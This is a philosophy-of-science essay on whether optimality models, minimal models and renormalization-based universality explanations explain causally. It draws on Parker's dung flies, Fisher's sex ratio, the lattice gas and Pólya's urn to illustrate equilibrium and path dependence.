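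Rice objected in *Optimality Explanations* that a correct prediction does not show that a model explains anything, because the model may have the wrong constraints and give the right number by accident. Eshel and Feldman's result doesn't rule this out. It concerns where populations end up, and a biologist still has to show that the population being studied faced the model's constraints. Rice is right, but Potochnik's conditions test whether someone has cited enough of the causes, assuming that the causes cited are real. She says in a footnote, which Rice quotes, that the model must also represent the actual dynamics accurately.

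His other objection is that leaving out causes does not make a model more general. A model with two causes and exact values for both may fit fewer systems than a model with five causes and only rough values. Parker's value of 156 minutes, for example, fits very few animals. This is true, but Potochnik can compare a model with a version that adds one requirement, which can never fit more systems than the original.

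The usual evolutionary reading of Parker's model assumes that flies reproduce asexually and that offspring copy their parents' mating time exactly. No flies do this, so the model, taken literally, applies to no population. Potochnik therefore needs to treat the false assumptions as a way of setting inheritance aside. Rice doubts that anyone can do this for all the false assumptions at once.

Potochnik's position is easier to defend if biologists claim less for their models. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008), she describes a "weak use" of an optimality model, in which the biologist claims only that it accurately represents the role of selection in producing the outcome. Other causes may then have moved the outcome away from the optimum. If Parker's model is used this way, the gap between the predicted 41 minutes and the observed 36 doesn't count against it, and he could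 look for the cause of the gap outside the model.

### Leaving out the route

Rice argues that optimality models often explain better because they leave causes out. If many different histories would have led dung flies to mate for about 40 minutes, that is worth knowing, and describing only one history would leave it out. Including a history may also make an explanation too specific. An explanation of why so many species have even sex ratios can't include the history of any one species, because the others don't share it.

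This is a good objection to Strevens, who holds that a model that leaves mechanisms unexplained gives at best a partial explanation. He calls such a model in ecology an "explanatory template", which biologists complete differently for each ecosystem. But someone who wants to know why many ecosystems behave alike may learn nothing more from the completed versions.

It is a much weaker objection to the idea that the models cite causes, because things with different histories can share a cause. Smoking explains why lung cancer is more common among smokers, though no two tumours developed in the same way. Rice also says that the history contains many difference-makers that the model omits. Some of them affected when the flies reached 40 minutes, or whether they stopped at 36 or 41. But if the flies would have ended up near 40 minutes without them, they made no difference to that result.

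Rice accepts that a model could leave out the path to the optimum and still describe the causes that act along it. He argues that optimality models don't describe those causes because the models make false assumptions.

### False assumptions

Rice lists six kinds of idealization that biologists commonly use in these models and argues that together they leave little or no accurate information about causes. The obvious reply is that each false assumption stands in for a weaker claim that may be true, and that the explanation needs only the weaker claim. The right-hand column of the table below gives such a claim for the dung flies.

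| False assumption | Weaker claim that the explanation needs |
|---|---|
| Eggs fertilized rise with mating time along a perfectly smooth curve | Extra minutes bring smaller and smaller gains, at roughly the rate Parker measured |
| Every possible mating time was available | Some flies mated for about 40 minutes |
| Selection maximizes eggs fertilized per minute | Males with a higher rate usually left more offspring |
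| Offspring copy their parents' mating time exactly | Offspring tended to resemble their parents |
| Conditions never changed | Conditions stayed similar for long enough |
| The population was infinite | The population was large enough that luck seldom outweighed selection |

All the weaker claims are about causes or the conditions in which those causes operated. If these claims are true, the model contains plenty of accurate information about why flies mate for as long as they do.

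Rice replies that the explanation doesn't work without the false assumptions. Biologists derive the equilibrium using laws of large numbers, which make chance effects vanish only when the population is infinite. Without that assumption, the model no longer implies that flies will reach the optimum. Rice takes this point from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who makes it about physics.

But without the idealizations, only the proof that flies will reach the optimum exactly fails. In a large finite population, the average would vary a little around the optimum, and a biologist could still conclude that it would probably be near 41 minutes. Real flies mate for 36 minutes, so biologists weren't trying to explain an average of exactly 41.

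Rice's argument would be stronger if selection and drift (the effect of chance on which traits spread) were not separate processes. Some philosophers think both are just statistical summaries of the same births and deaths. If they are right, assuming an infinite population changes the description of all those births and deaths, rather than removing drift and leaving an accurate picture of selection. Rice mentions this view without endorsing it. His argument is also stronger against game-theoretic models, which need many more idealizations.

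I think many readers will feel that Rice goes too far when he writes that a population only has to behave "as if" it were optimizing.

He means that the optimization assumptions need not be true of any causal process along the way. Yet in the same paper he requires an explanatory model to make accurate optimization assumptions about its target. Suppose that dung flies mate for 36 minutes because their sperm ducts take that long to empty, and that the number of eggs a male fertilized never affected how the trait evolved. The population would still appear to maximize eggs per minute, but Parker's model would not explain why, as in the case of the ball placed by hand at the bottom of the bowl.

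### Can anyone intervene on a trade-off?

Rice's remaining argument is about trade-offs, which he thinks provide most of the explanation in an optimality model. The lapwing's energy use does not cause its chance of scanning old ground, nor does that chance cause its energy use. On Lewis's account, causes are events, and a trade-off is not an event. Rice also borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's idea that causes do something specific, such as push, feed or compress, which a trade-off between two averages does not.

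He adds that causal explanations describe change over time, whereas Parker's diagram shows a line touching a curve, with no sequence of events. But Rice himself says that the diagram doesn't explain the flies' behaviour without the optimization assumptions, and those are about change over time. They imply that males with a higher rate of fertilization leave more offspring, generation after generation, until the average mating time is near the optimum. The curve also summarizes a causal process, in which one male's sperm physically displaces another's.

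Woodward counts a factor as a cause if intervening on it would change the outcome, and changing the resources parents need to raise a son looks like an intervention. Fisher's result implies that if a new parasite attacked only young males, so that parents had to put more resources into each son, the share of sons would fall.

Rice anticipates this objection and replies that nobody could change the trade-off by itself. The parasite might also weaken the sons that survived, change how males compete for mates, and leave parents with less food for themselves. In the model, one can change the resources needed to raise a son and hold everything else fixed, but Rice thinks this separation is an illusion created by the idealizations. He argues that the dung flies are an even harder case for the interventionist, because their trade-off rests on the principle that a minute spent on one task can't go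 to another, and it is unclear what changing that principle would mean.

The dung fly example does not distinguish between two kinds of fact that the model uses. Nobody can change the fact that a minute can be spent only once, but someone could change the 156 minutes by releasing extra females into a pasture, which would shorten the search. Parker's curve also came from experiments in which researchers intervened by interrupting matings. The explanation of a stick's shadow likewise relies on trigonometry, which nobody can alter, but it is still causal because someone can cut the stick.

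Rice's worry about entangled causes is more serious, and the flies illustrate it. Simmons and colleagues report that small males take longer to find and guard a female and also transfer sperm more slowly. Comparing small males with large ones therefore changes both the search time and the fertilization curve. But this is an ordinary problem in designing experiments. To change only the search time, a researcher could use males of one size and vary the number of females. For some traits, a clean separation may be impossible, but Woodward's account doesn't require that anyone be able to achieve it in practice.

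Entanglement is also a problem for Rice's own view. He thinks optimality models explain by showing how the outcome would have differed under different constraints. To work out what would have happened if sons had taken twice as many resources to raise, we have to decide which other facts to hold fixed, and an intervention is one way to decide. If those facts can't be held fixed even in principle, it is hard to see what makes Rice's statement about the sex ratio true.

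### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

David Kaplan and Carl Craver would reject many optimality explanations for a different reason. In a 2011 paper about neuroscience, they argued that an explanatory model must "reveal the causal structure of the mechanism", as Rice quotes them. The relations between variables in the model must correspond to causal relations between the parts of the mechanism. On this view, a model of the heart explains the pulse if its variables match the chambers and valves and how they act on one another.

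Parker's model doesn't meet this demand. Its variables are a duration, an average waiting time and a number of eggs, none of which is a part of a fly. Potochnik could reply that the model maps onto natural selection, a causal process in the population. That would satisfy a loose version of the demand, but Kaplan and Craver also require an explanation to describe the component parts and how they are organized. Rice argues that Parker's model explains without meeting the demand, and concludes that the demand is wrong.

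Later research on the flies suggests that the demand is reasonable for some questions and too strict for others. Biologists first thought that a male's sperm flowed straight into the female's sperm stores and pushed out an equal amount of his rivals'. A model of this process closely fitted the relation between mating time and eggs fertilized. It also accurately predicted how mating time varies with male size, except for very small males, which mated for much less time than predicted. Anatomical and isotope-labelling studies then showed that sperm first enter a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry them to the stores. When researchers simulated this indirect route, the predictions fitted males of all sizes.

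So a biologist must know the correct mechanism to explain how long very small males mate. The explanation of why flies in general mate for about 40 minutes still held after the supposed mechanism turned out to be wrong, because it depended only on the curve, and either mechanism could produce roughly that curve.

Kaplan and Craver could accept everything Rice says about optimality models and still conclude that the models don't explain. Târziu (2019), in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism*, argues that Rice's 2012 argument leads to this conclusion. If people thought the models were explanatory because they cited causes, and Rice shows that they don't, he has removed the reason for thinking them explanatory and needs to give another. He can't simply appeal to what biologists think, because prominent biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, have disputed the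 value of optimality models.

Part of the reason, according to Rice's later paper, is that an optimality model shows why the outcome was to be expected. Târziu replies that this is too broad, because any reliable forecasting method gives people reason to expect something, and so does astrology for those who believe in it. Rice himself says that an outcome can be expected without being explained, so expectability can't settle the matter.

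Târziu also claims that Rice has the reasoning backwards. When the prediction fits the flies, biologists conclude that the optimization assumptions were correct, so those assumptions can't be their reason for expecting the optimum. This argument is less convincing. Footprints in the snow are evidence that a fox went by, and the fox still explains the footprints. Similarly, the 36 minutes can be evidence that selection favoured a high rate of fertilization, while that selection helps to explain the 36 minutes. Independent evidence would strengthen the case, and Parker's experiments supplied some.

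Rice's best independent reason for counting optimality models as explanations is Woodward's idea that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward did not design this idea to support optimality models, and they fit it rather well.

### What would have changed the outcome

On the invented curve, halving the time for searching and guarding from 156 to 78 minutes lowers the optimum from 41 minutes to about 33, and doubling it to 312 raises the optimum to about 50. If every female carried twice as many eggs, the optimum would not change, since staying and leaving would both become twice as valuable. But a male who meets a rare female with twice the usual number of eggs should stay for about 52 minutes, because the next female will probably be ordinary.

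Potochnik and Rice can both accept these results. Observations of real flies fit the general pattern. Small males, which take longer to find and guard a female, mate for longer. Males also mate for longer with large females, which carry more eggs. When a male takes over a female who is already laying, he mates for longer if she has more eggs left, though the effect is slightly weaker than the model predicts.

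These observations show individual males adjusting to their circumstances, which is not quite what the model is supposed to explain. The model gives the same optimum whether flies inherit a flexible rule for how long to mate or each inherits a fixed mating time. With a flexible rule, males in a pasture with few females might mate for longer straight away, whereas with fixed times the average would change only over many generations.

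The remaining dispute is over how to understand "would have". Woodward allowed in 2003 that an explanation may be non-causal if it shows how the outcome would have differed but we can't interpret that difference as the result of an intervention. Rice argues that many optimality models are explanations of this kind. He adds that an explanation should show both what the outcome depends on and what it doesn't, and he thinks idealizations help by removing details that don't matter.

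For the dung flies, the causal reading seems better, because someone could change the search time and the model predicts a specific result. Rice's reading is more plausible for models whose false assumptions have no obvious true replacements. He allows that the dependence in such a model may hold only in an imaginary population, such as an infinite one that mates at random. He then has to explain why we can learn anything about a real population from facts about an imaginary one.

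## Universality classes and minimal models

Rice and Robert Batterman use an idea from physics to explain how facts about an imaginary population can teach us about a real one. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), they argue that a model can get nearly everything about a system wrong and still help to explain its behaviour, provided that the model and the system belong to the same universality class. A universality class is a set of systems that differ in detail but behave alike on a large scale. Physicists sort systems into these classes with a procedure called renormalization, which is easiest to follow in an example from probability theory.

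### Adding random numbers

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random numbers roughly follows a bell curve, even if the numbers themselves do not. The simplest version requires only that the numbers come from the same distribution and that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is finite.

The times between calls on a quiet telephone line have a lopsided distribution, because most are short and a few are very long. We subtract the average from each time, so that the mean is zero, and choose units in which the variance is one. We then add two independent times and divide the sum by the square root of 2. Adding doubles the variance and dividing halves it, so the variance stays at one, but the shape of the distribution changes. We can repeat the step with two independent numbers drawn from the new distribution.

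Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. When the mean is zero and the variance is one, the skewness is the average cube of the numbers. Adding two independent numbers doubles this average, and dividing the sum by √2 divides the average by (√2)³, or 2√2. Each step therefore multiplies the skewness by 1/√2, and after ten steps it is 1/32 of its original value. Excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier the tails are than a bell curve's, halves at every step.

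| Steps | Times added together | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The bell curve is a *fixed point* of this procedure, meaning the procedure leaves it unchanged. If two independent numbers follow the bell curve, their sum divided by √2 follows the same bell curve.

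The finer details of the shape disappear too. Statisticians describe a well-behaved distribution with a series of numbers called cumulants, which begins with the mean, the variance, and measures of lopsidedness and of the tails. Each step multiplies the nth cumulant by

2^(1 − n/2)

The mean would grow by a factor of √2 at each step if we hadn't set it to zero. The variance stays the same, and every higher cumulant shrinks. Physicists call a quantity *relevant* if it grows under such a procedure, *irrelevant* if it shrinks, and *marginal* if it does neither.

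Some distributions never approach the bell curve. Suppose a lamp stands one metre from an endless straight wall and flashes in random directions towards it. Most of the spots of light land near the lamp, but a few land so far away that the variance of their positions is infinite. Adding two positions and dividing by √2 gives a distribution of the same shape that is √2 times as wide, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide. Dividing by 2 instead leaves the distribution unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of this slightly different procedure. Ten of these steps average 1,024 positions, so that average is as widely scattered as the position of a single spot.

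This explains why sums of telephone waits, dice throws and many kinds of measurement error look alike, and why sums of the lamp's spots look different. A real sum of telephone waits only approximates the bell curve, because a little of the lopsidedness of the individual waits always remains.

### From numbers to magnets

In some magnets, each atom acts like a tiny magnet that can point only up or down, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Above a critical temperature, heat scrambles the directions and the material loses its magnetism. The Ising model represents such a magnet as a grid of spins, each equal to +1 or −1, with energy

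H = −J Σ s_i s_j − h Σ s_i

The first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of spins, and J measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. The second sum runs over all the spins, and h is the strength of any outside magnetic field.

As the temperature T rises towards the critical temperature T_c with no outside field, the magnetization M falls to zero following a power law:

M ∝ |t|^β, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c

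In three dimensions, the critical exponent β is about 0.33, so coming ten times closer to the critical temperature cuts the magnetization to a little less than half. The difference in density between liquid water and its vapour shrinks with the same exponent near water's critical point, even though water contains nothing like a grid of atomic magnets.

It is hard to derive this directly from the behaviour of the atoms, because near the critical temperature the correlation length becomes enormous. This is roughly the distance over which spins influence one another, so one can't study a few atoms at a time. Sullivan's *Universality Caused* describes a way around this that the physicist Leo Kadanoff developed in 1966. One divides a flat grid into blocks of four spins and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of them do, choosing at random if they tie. One then shrinks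 the picture so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were. The new grid has a quarter as many spins, and the interactions between them are slightly different.

Each step halves the correlation length, measured in grid spacings, so a correlation length of 1,000 spacings falls to about one after ten steps. At a fixed point, the step leaves the correlation length unchanged, so that length must be zero or infinite. An infinite correlation length corresponds to the critical temperature, where the pattern of spins looks statistically the same after any number of steps.

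The blocking procedure changes one set of interactions into another, just as the adding procedure changes one distribution into another. In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017) describe what happens near a critical fixed point. A small departure from the fixed point can be split into parts, and a step that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies each part by b^y, where y is different for each part. The parts with a positive y grow, including the distance from the critical temperature. The parts with a negative y, which include most of the fine detail about how atoms interact, shrink as the skewness did. Materials that differ only in the shrinking parts have the same critical exponents and belong to the same universality class, which depends on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the spins and how far the interactions reach.

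### The lattice gas

Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of flowing liquid called the lattice gas. Its particles move along a hexagonal grid, one grid spacing at a time, in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, they all turn by 60 degrees. No real liquid works like this, but if you run the model with thousands of particles and average their motion over small regions, they flow very much like a liquid.

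When a liquid moves slowly and smoothly between two walls, for example, its speed follows a parabola:

v(y) = v_max × (1 − y²/a²)

Here y is the distance from the middle and a is the distance from the middle to either wall. Halfway to the wall, the liquid moves at three quarters of its greatest speed. The lattice gas reproduces this parabola.

The model shares three features with ordinary liquids. Each particle affects only its close neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the flow has no preferred direction on a large scale (symmetry). The symmetry depends on the grid. With six directions, the differences between them average out on a large scale, but with the four directions of a square grid they don't, and the model doesn't flow like a liquid.

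The obvious account of why the lattice gas explains anything is that it represents these three features correctly and that they are the features that matter. Batterman and Rice call this a "common features" account. They put most theories of explanation in this group, including those of Salmon, Strevens and Woodward, because all of them hold that a model explains by accurately representing something about its target. Batterman and Rice think this is a mistake, because a list of shared features leaves three questions unanswered:

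1. Why are these features necessary for the behaviour?
2. Why do the other details, which vary from system to system, not matter?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They argue that renormalization answers all three. It removes details step by step without changing the large-scale behaviour, which shows why those details don't matter. The features that remain are the ones the behaviour requires. They add that working out which systems belong to the class also shows, as a "by-product", why these are the features the systems share. A model that looks nothing like water can then help to explain how water flows, because we have a proof that the differences between them don't affect the large-scale behaviour.

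### What a proof of irrelevance explains

Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, replies that renormalization shows *that* the details are irrelevant, but not *why*. He compares this with the fact that the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Someone can know this fact without knowing why it is true.

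I think the example of the telephone waits shows that this objection is too strong.

We could learn that their lopsidedness is irrelevant by adding up millions of waits on a computer and seeing that the totals follow a bell curve. That would be like what we know about the cerebellum. The calculation also shows why the lopsidedness is irrelevant, because adding two numbers doubles the average cube and dividing the sum by √2 more than undoes the doubling. Povich concedes in a footnote that, for the lattice gas, the line between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why is blurry.

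His objection works much better against the claim that renormalization explains why the systems share their features. The central limit theorem doesn't explain why telephone waits have a finite variance, and to find out we would have to look at how people make calls. Povich's own example is the liquid crystal, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up. This gives it a preferred direction, so the usual equations for liquids need extra terms to describe it. To learn why water has the symmetry and a liquid crystal lacks it, we have to study their molecules.

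Batterman and Rice may have conflated two questions. One is why locality, conservation and symmetry matter for the flow while colour and chemical composition do not, and renormalization can answer it. The other is why water has those features.

### Fisher's model without renormalization

Batterman and Rice apply the same idea to Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio. The populations with equal numbers of males and females make up the universality class, and Fisher's model is the minimal model, a deliberately unrealistic model that helps explain a pattern the whole class shares. The populations' common feature is what Batterman and Rice call linear substitution cost, which Povich takes to mean that sons and daughters require the same resources on average.

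But nobody has carried out renormalization on populations, for example by replacing each block of four deer with one average deer and showing that the sex ratio stays the same. Batterman and Rice write that there are "a number of techniques" for showing that details are irrelevant, but Povich complains that they don't say which ones would work in biology.

Fisher's argument itself proves that some details don't matter, without any averaging over blocks. For example, the number of mates each male has doesn't matter, because the argument uses only averages.

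Eshel and Feldman's result about local optima, on which Potochnik also relied, is the best candidate for showing that the details of inheritance are irrelevant. If it applies, species with different genetics that face the same trade-off should often end up with the same sex ratio. This is a real but narrow argument, since it doesn't show that a species is large enough for luck not to matter, or that its conditions stayed the same for long enough. It also concerns where a population ends up as it changes over time, so it is closer to the argument from the shape of the bowl than to Kadanoff's blocks.

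Sex ratios also don't fall into separate classes as magnets do. Saatsi and Reutlinger note that there are relatively few universality classes of critical behaviour, and a slight change in the interactions between atoms usually leaves a material in the same class with exactly the same exponents. By contrast, if sons come to need slightly more resources, Fisher's equilibrium moves slightly towards daughters. In Hamilton's wasps, the share of sons is a quarter when two mothers share a host, a third when three do, and three eighths when four do. Batterman and Rice have therefore grouped species by their outcome, without an independent procedure that would put them in the same group. They can still say that many differences between the species are irrelevant, but it is hard to see what calling the species a universality class adds.

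### Does an explanation have to answer the three questions?

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that an explanation which cites common features need not explain why those features are common. If we explain how a liquid flows by citing one of its symmetries, we may still wonder why it has that symmetry, but that further question doesn't make the original explanation incomplete. Povich independently makes the same point and adds that requiring every explanation to explain the facts it cites would start a regress, and nearly every explanation in science would fail.

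Povich also gives an everyday example, in which apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Their colours don't matter, and one could work out why by studying the physics of colour, but nobody needs to do that before explaining why the objects roll. There may also be no good answer to why all three are round, since they became round for unrelated reasons.

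McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice. He argues that Lange has misunderstood what they are trying to explain, which is a pattern across many different systems and not the behaviour of a single one. The lattice gas flows like water, but the resemblance could be a coincidence. McKenna thinks that until we have answered the three questions, and so know why so many different systems flow this way, we can use the model to calculate or predict, but not to explain.

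McKenna's argument works well when the question is why the details don't matter. The lattice gas model is inaccurate in almost every respect, so we need some reason to think that its errors are harmless. This need is easy to overlook in Povich's example because everyone already knows that colour doesn't affect rolling. It is far less obvious that particles confined to a grid and able to move in only six directions should flow like a liquid.

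The argument doesn't work for the question of why the systems share their features. If we know that apples and bowling balls are both round and that only roundness matters, we can explain why both roll without knowing how either became round.

Having good reason to trust a model is different from having an explanation. Tests on a thousand liquids could convince engineers that the lattice gas is reliable without explaining anything. Povich accepts that renormalization is essential for discovering which features matter, but denies that it is part of what explains the behaviour once we have discovered them. Whether he is right depends on what we want to explain. Someone who asks why water flows in a parabola may need only the three features, but someone who asks why water and oil flow alike despite their different molecules also needs to know why those differences have no effect.

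### Which system explains which?

Lange also objects that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same universality class, then water should explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists don't explain the behaviour of simple models by citing messy real systems. The problem of the stick and the shadow arises again here, because sharing a class is a symmetrical relation, unlike explanation.

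McKenna replies that the lattice gas doesn't explain water. The argument that sorts systems into the class explains the pattern, and the model and the water are both just members of the class. This answers Lange's objection, but it leaves the minimal model with a surprisingly small part in a "minimal model explanation". Batterman and Rice began by asking what makes such a model explanatory, and on McKenna's reading the model by itself explains nothing. It is a convenient member of the class because we can calculate its behaviour and then expect the same behaviour in the others.

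Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's view turns into the kind of view they reject, because all the systems in a class share the feature of reaching the same fixed point under renormalization. McKenna replies that even if this counts as a common feature, it isn't an accuracy condition, as a common features account would require. The lattice gas's explanatory power doesn't come from accurately representing water's tendency to reach a fixed point.

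McKenna is right about the definition, but Povich's version of the objection doesn't depend on it. Systems reach the same fixed point because of more basic features. Telephone waits reach the bell curve because they are independent and have a finite variance, so we have to look at those features to know what would have stopped them. Povich therefore says that the lattice gas explains because it accurately represents locality, conservation and symmetry, and that physicists use renormalization to find out that the flow depends only on these features.

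### What the critical exponents depend on

Saatsi and Reutlinger also find Batterman and Rice's account unconvincing, and cite Lange's objections among others. Their own account starts from physicists' need to explain why critical exponents such as β depend on the number of dimensions and on so little else. Before renormalization, physicists already had a theory in which very different materials behave alike near their critical points, but it made them too much alike. It put β at one half in any number of dimensions, so coming ten times closer to the critical temperature should always cut the magnetization to about 32 percent of its previous value. The true figure is about 47 percent in a three-dimensional Ising magnet and 75 percent in a two-dimensional one, where β is one eighth.

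On their account, renormalization explains this because it meets two conditions. One can infer the exponents from the theory, and the theory also shows how they would differ if the material had a different number of dimensions, a different symmetry or a sufficiently different interaction range. The second condition is Woodward's, without his requirement that the differences come from interventions.

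This seems better than an account that relies only on irrelevance. A complete list of things that don't affect the exponents would explain nothing unless we also knew what does. In practice, physicists learn both from the same calculation, which shows which quantities shrink and which grow.

Their account also helps with a worry about infinity. At a critical fixed point the correlation length is infinite, but no real magnet is infinitely large. Batterman thinks the explanation needs the appeal to infinity, and the philosopher Margaret Morrison concludes that universal behaviour can't be reduced to the behaviour of finitely many atoms. Saatsi and Reutlinger grant, for the sake of argument, that physicists can't do without fixed points. They reply that the exponents don't depend on the fixed point as they do on the number of dimensions, because nobody explains the exponents by working out what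 would have happened if the fixed point had been different. They see the fixed point as a tool for describing how large but finite magnets behave.

The bell curve is likewise useful for describing the sum of 1,024 telephone waits, even though that sum never follows it exactly. The infinite population in an optimality model can be useful in the same way, as long as biologists have some idea of how large a real population has to be for the model to approximate it well.

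### Is renormalization a causal explanation?

Saatsi and Reutlinger think the explanation is mathematical, not causal. Given the laws of physics and a particular blocking procedure, it is mathematically necessary that two materials belong to the same class. Reutlinger argued earlier that the steps of renormalization don't describe causes and effects. The energy function before a step doesn't come earlier in time than the one after it, and both describe the same material.

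Sullivan accepts this but doesn't think it settles anything, because leaving out detail is never a physical event, even when the resulting explanation is plainly causal. For example, the gas law leaves out individual molecules, but we can still use it to describe what made a sealed glass container burst. A magnet's original energy function gives causal information because it describes how the spins interact. After a blocking step, the new function describes the same interactions on a larger scale. Sullivan contrasts this with a parent who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by three. That explanation doesn't depend on anything about strawberries or the laws of physics.

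She then separates explaining how one material behaves from explaining why different materials behave alike, and argues that the second kind of explanation can be causal too. Golden moles and marsupial moles aren't closely related, but they have similar claws and poor sight because they live in similar habitats. When a plane accelerates for take-off, helium and hydrogen balloons in the cabin both move forward, because the air pressure is higher at the back and both gases are lighter than air. This one explanation is causal even though it leaves out what is special about each gas.

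Saatsi and Reutlinger give an example that helps her. A three-dimensional block made of flat layers behaves like a two-dimensional magnet if spins in different layers don't interact. So reducing the interaction between layers to zero would change β from about 0.33 to 1/8. That looks like an intervention in Woodward's sense, even though it changes something as abstract as the number of dimensions.

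Some features on which universal behaviour depends are not like this. Povich thinks that the resources needed to raise sons and daughters can plausibly count as a cause of the sex ratio, but he can't see how anyone could intervene on the conservation of momentum. He also denies that the shape of a liquid crystal's molecules causes it to flow as it does, because the molecules are parts of the liquid and a part doesn't cause what the whole does. These cases aren't a problem for his view, which allows an explanation to cite any feature on which the outcome depends.

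Batterman has since given a different reason for thinking that the explanation is not causal. As Sullivan reports his view, the structure of the whole space of possible models (which models lead to which fixed points) explains why small-scale interactions are irrelevant, and the causal features of individual systems do not. Sullivan replies that comparing many models can be part of a causal explanation, as when weather forecasters use several models at once to learn about the causes of the weather.

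The forecasters are a weak comparison because all their models represent the same atmosphere, whereas the space of models in renormalization includes materials that nobody has made. Batterman seems right that the structure of this space doesn't cause anything. But the explanation still gives us information about causes, even though it is mathematical, because it shows that some interactions between atoms affect the critical exponents and others don't. Sullivan claims only that her opponents haven't ruled out a causal reading, and that seems correct.

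### Different routes and different systems

An equilibrium explanation shows that one system would have reached the same outcome by many routes, whereas an explanation by universality shows that many different systems behave alike. The two are easy to confuse, partly because physicists also talk about basins of attraction when they discuss renormalization. A ball in a bowl physically rolls to the bottom of its basin, but a basin in renormalization contains possible models. Each step from one model to the next describes the system, such as a magnet, more coarsely, and as Saatsi and Reutlinger emphasize, the step doesn't correspond to any physical change.

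The bowl can illustrate both kinds of explanation. Suppose we have many smooth bowls of different shapes. Near the bottom, the height of one of them at a distance x from the lowest point is

h(x) = ax² + bx³ + cx⁴ + …

If we magnify the picture by two horizontally and four vertically, a stays the same, b halves, and c falls to a quarter. After a few magnifications only the parabola ax² is left, just as only the bell curve was left after adding enough telephone waits. This explains why, in almost any smooth bowl, a small swing of the ball takes nearly the same time whether it is one millimetre wide or two. The exception is a bowl so flat at the bottom that a and b are both zero and the height is cx⁴, where a swing half as wide takes twice as long.

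Either explanation can hold without the other. In a bowl with two hollows, the shape doesn't explain why the ball ended up in the left one, but small swings in either hollow still take nearly the same time whatever their width. In a bowl shaped like an ice-cream cone, the ball comes to rest at the point wherever it starts, so the equilibrium explanation works, but the bowl doesn't look like a parabola near the point at any magnification.

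Fisher's argument can explain both why one species would have reached an even sex ratio from many earlier ratios and why species with different mating habits have even ratios today. For the first, a biologist has to know how selection acts on that species at each ratio, and for the second, she has to know that the differences between species don't change the equilibrium. Similarly, training one network design repeatedly from different random weights tests whether the starting point matters, whereas studies of universality in deep learning may also compare networks with different designs.

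## Path dependence: when the outcome depends on the route

An equilibrium explanation can leave out the route only if the route made no difference to the outcome. An outcome is path-dependent if the route did make a difference, even with the same conditions at the end. If O is the outcome, F the final conditions and R the route, path dependence means that for some routes

Pr(O | F and R) ≠ Pr(O | F)

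The final conditions are the forces and limits acting on the system at the end, such as the food in a flask of bacteria. They don't include the state the system has reached, because that state includes the outcome.

Path dependence requires earlier events to affect later ones, so chance alone isn't enough. The last of a hundred coin tosses could go either way, but the earlier tosses don't affect it. Biologists use "contingency" for both ideas. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that it can mean an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one.

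Path dependence also differs from sensitivity to the starting point. In the syrup-filled bowl with two hollows, the release point alone determines where the ball settles. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Eric Desjardins. For example, a man's chance of dying from radiation depends largely on the dose he received at Chernobyl, which is an initial condition. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also affect the probability. To test for path dependence in this strict sense, we therefore have to keep both the starting point and the final conditions the same.

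### Pólya's urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is an example of path dependence. It starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next ball is red with probability 2/3. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of two reds and then a black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds have the same probability, so the chance of exactly two reds in three draws is also 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of exactly one red and of no reds are 1/4 each.

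The same thing happens with any number of draws. The probability of a particular sequence of n draws with k reds is

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The order doesn't matter, because changing it only rearranges the factors in the numerator. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two expressions gives

Pr(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1)

After 99 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 99 therefore has a probability of exactly 1 percent.

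Each run nevertheless settles down, because one more ball changes the share of red less and less. If the urn holds N balls and a share s of them is red, the share it finally settles at has an average of s and a standard deviation of

√(s(1 − s)/(N + 1))

With 60 red balls out of 100, the final share of red will probably be between 50 and 70 percent. With 6,000 out of 10,000, it will probably be between 59 and 61 percent. Over many runs, the final shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

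An equilibrium explanation can show why nothing pulls the share of red in this urn towards a particular value. The next ball added is red with probability s, the current share of red, so on average the share doesn't change. If we instead add a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, a mostly red urn gains more black balls than red ones, and the share of red approaches one half in every run. The rarer colour gains, much as the rarer sex does in Fisher's argument, and we can explain the even split without listing the draws.

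Pólya's rule explains why the share of red settles and why no value is more likely than another, but only the draws can explain why a particular run settles at 73 percent rather than 20 percent.

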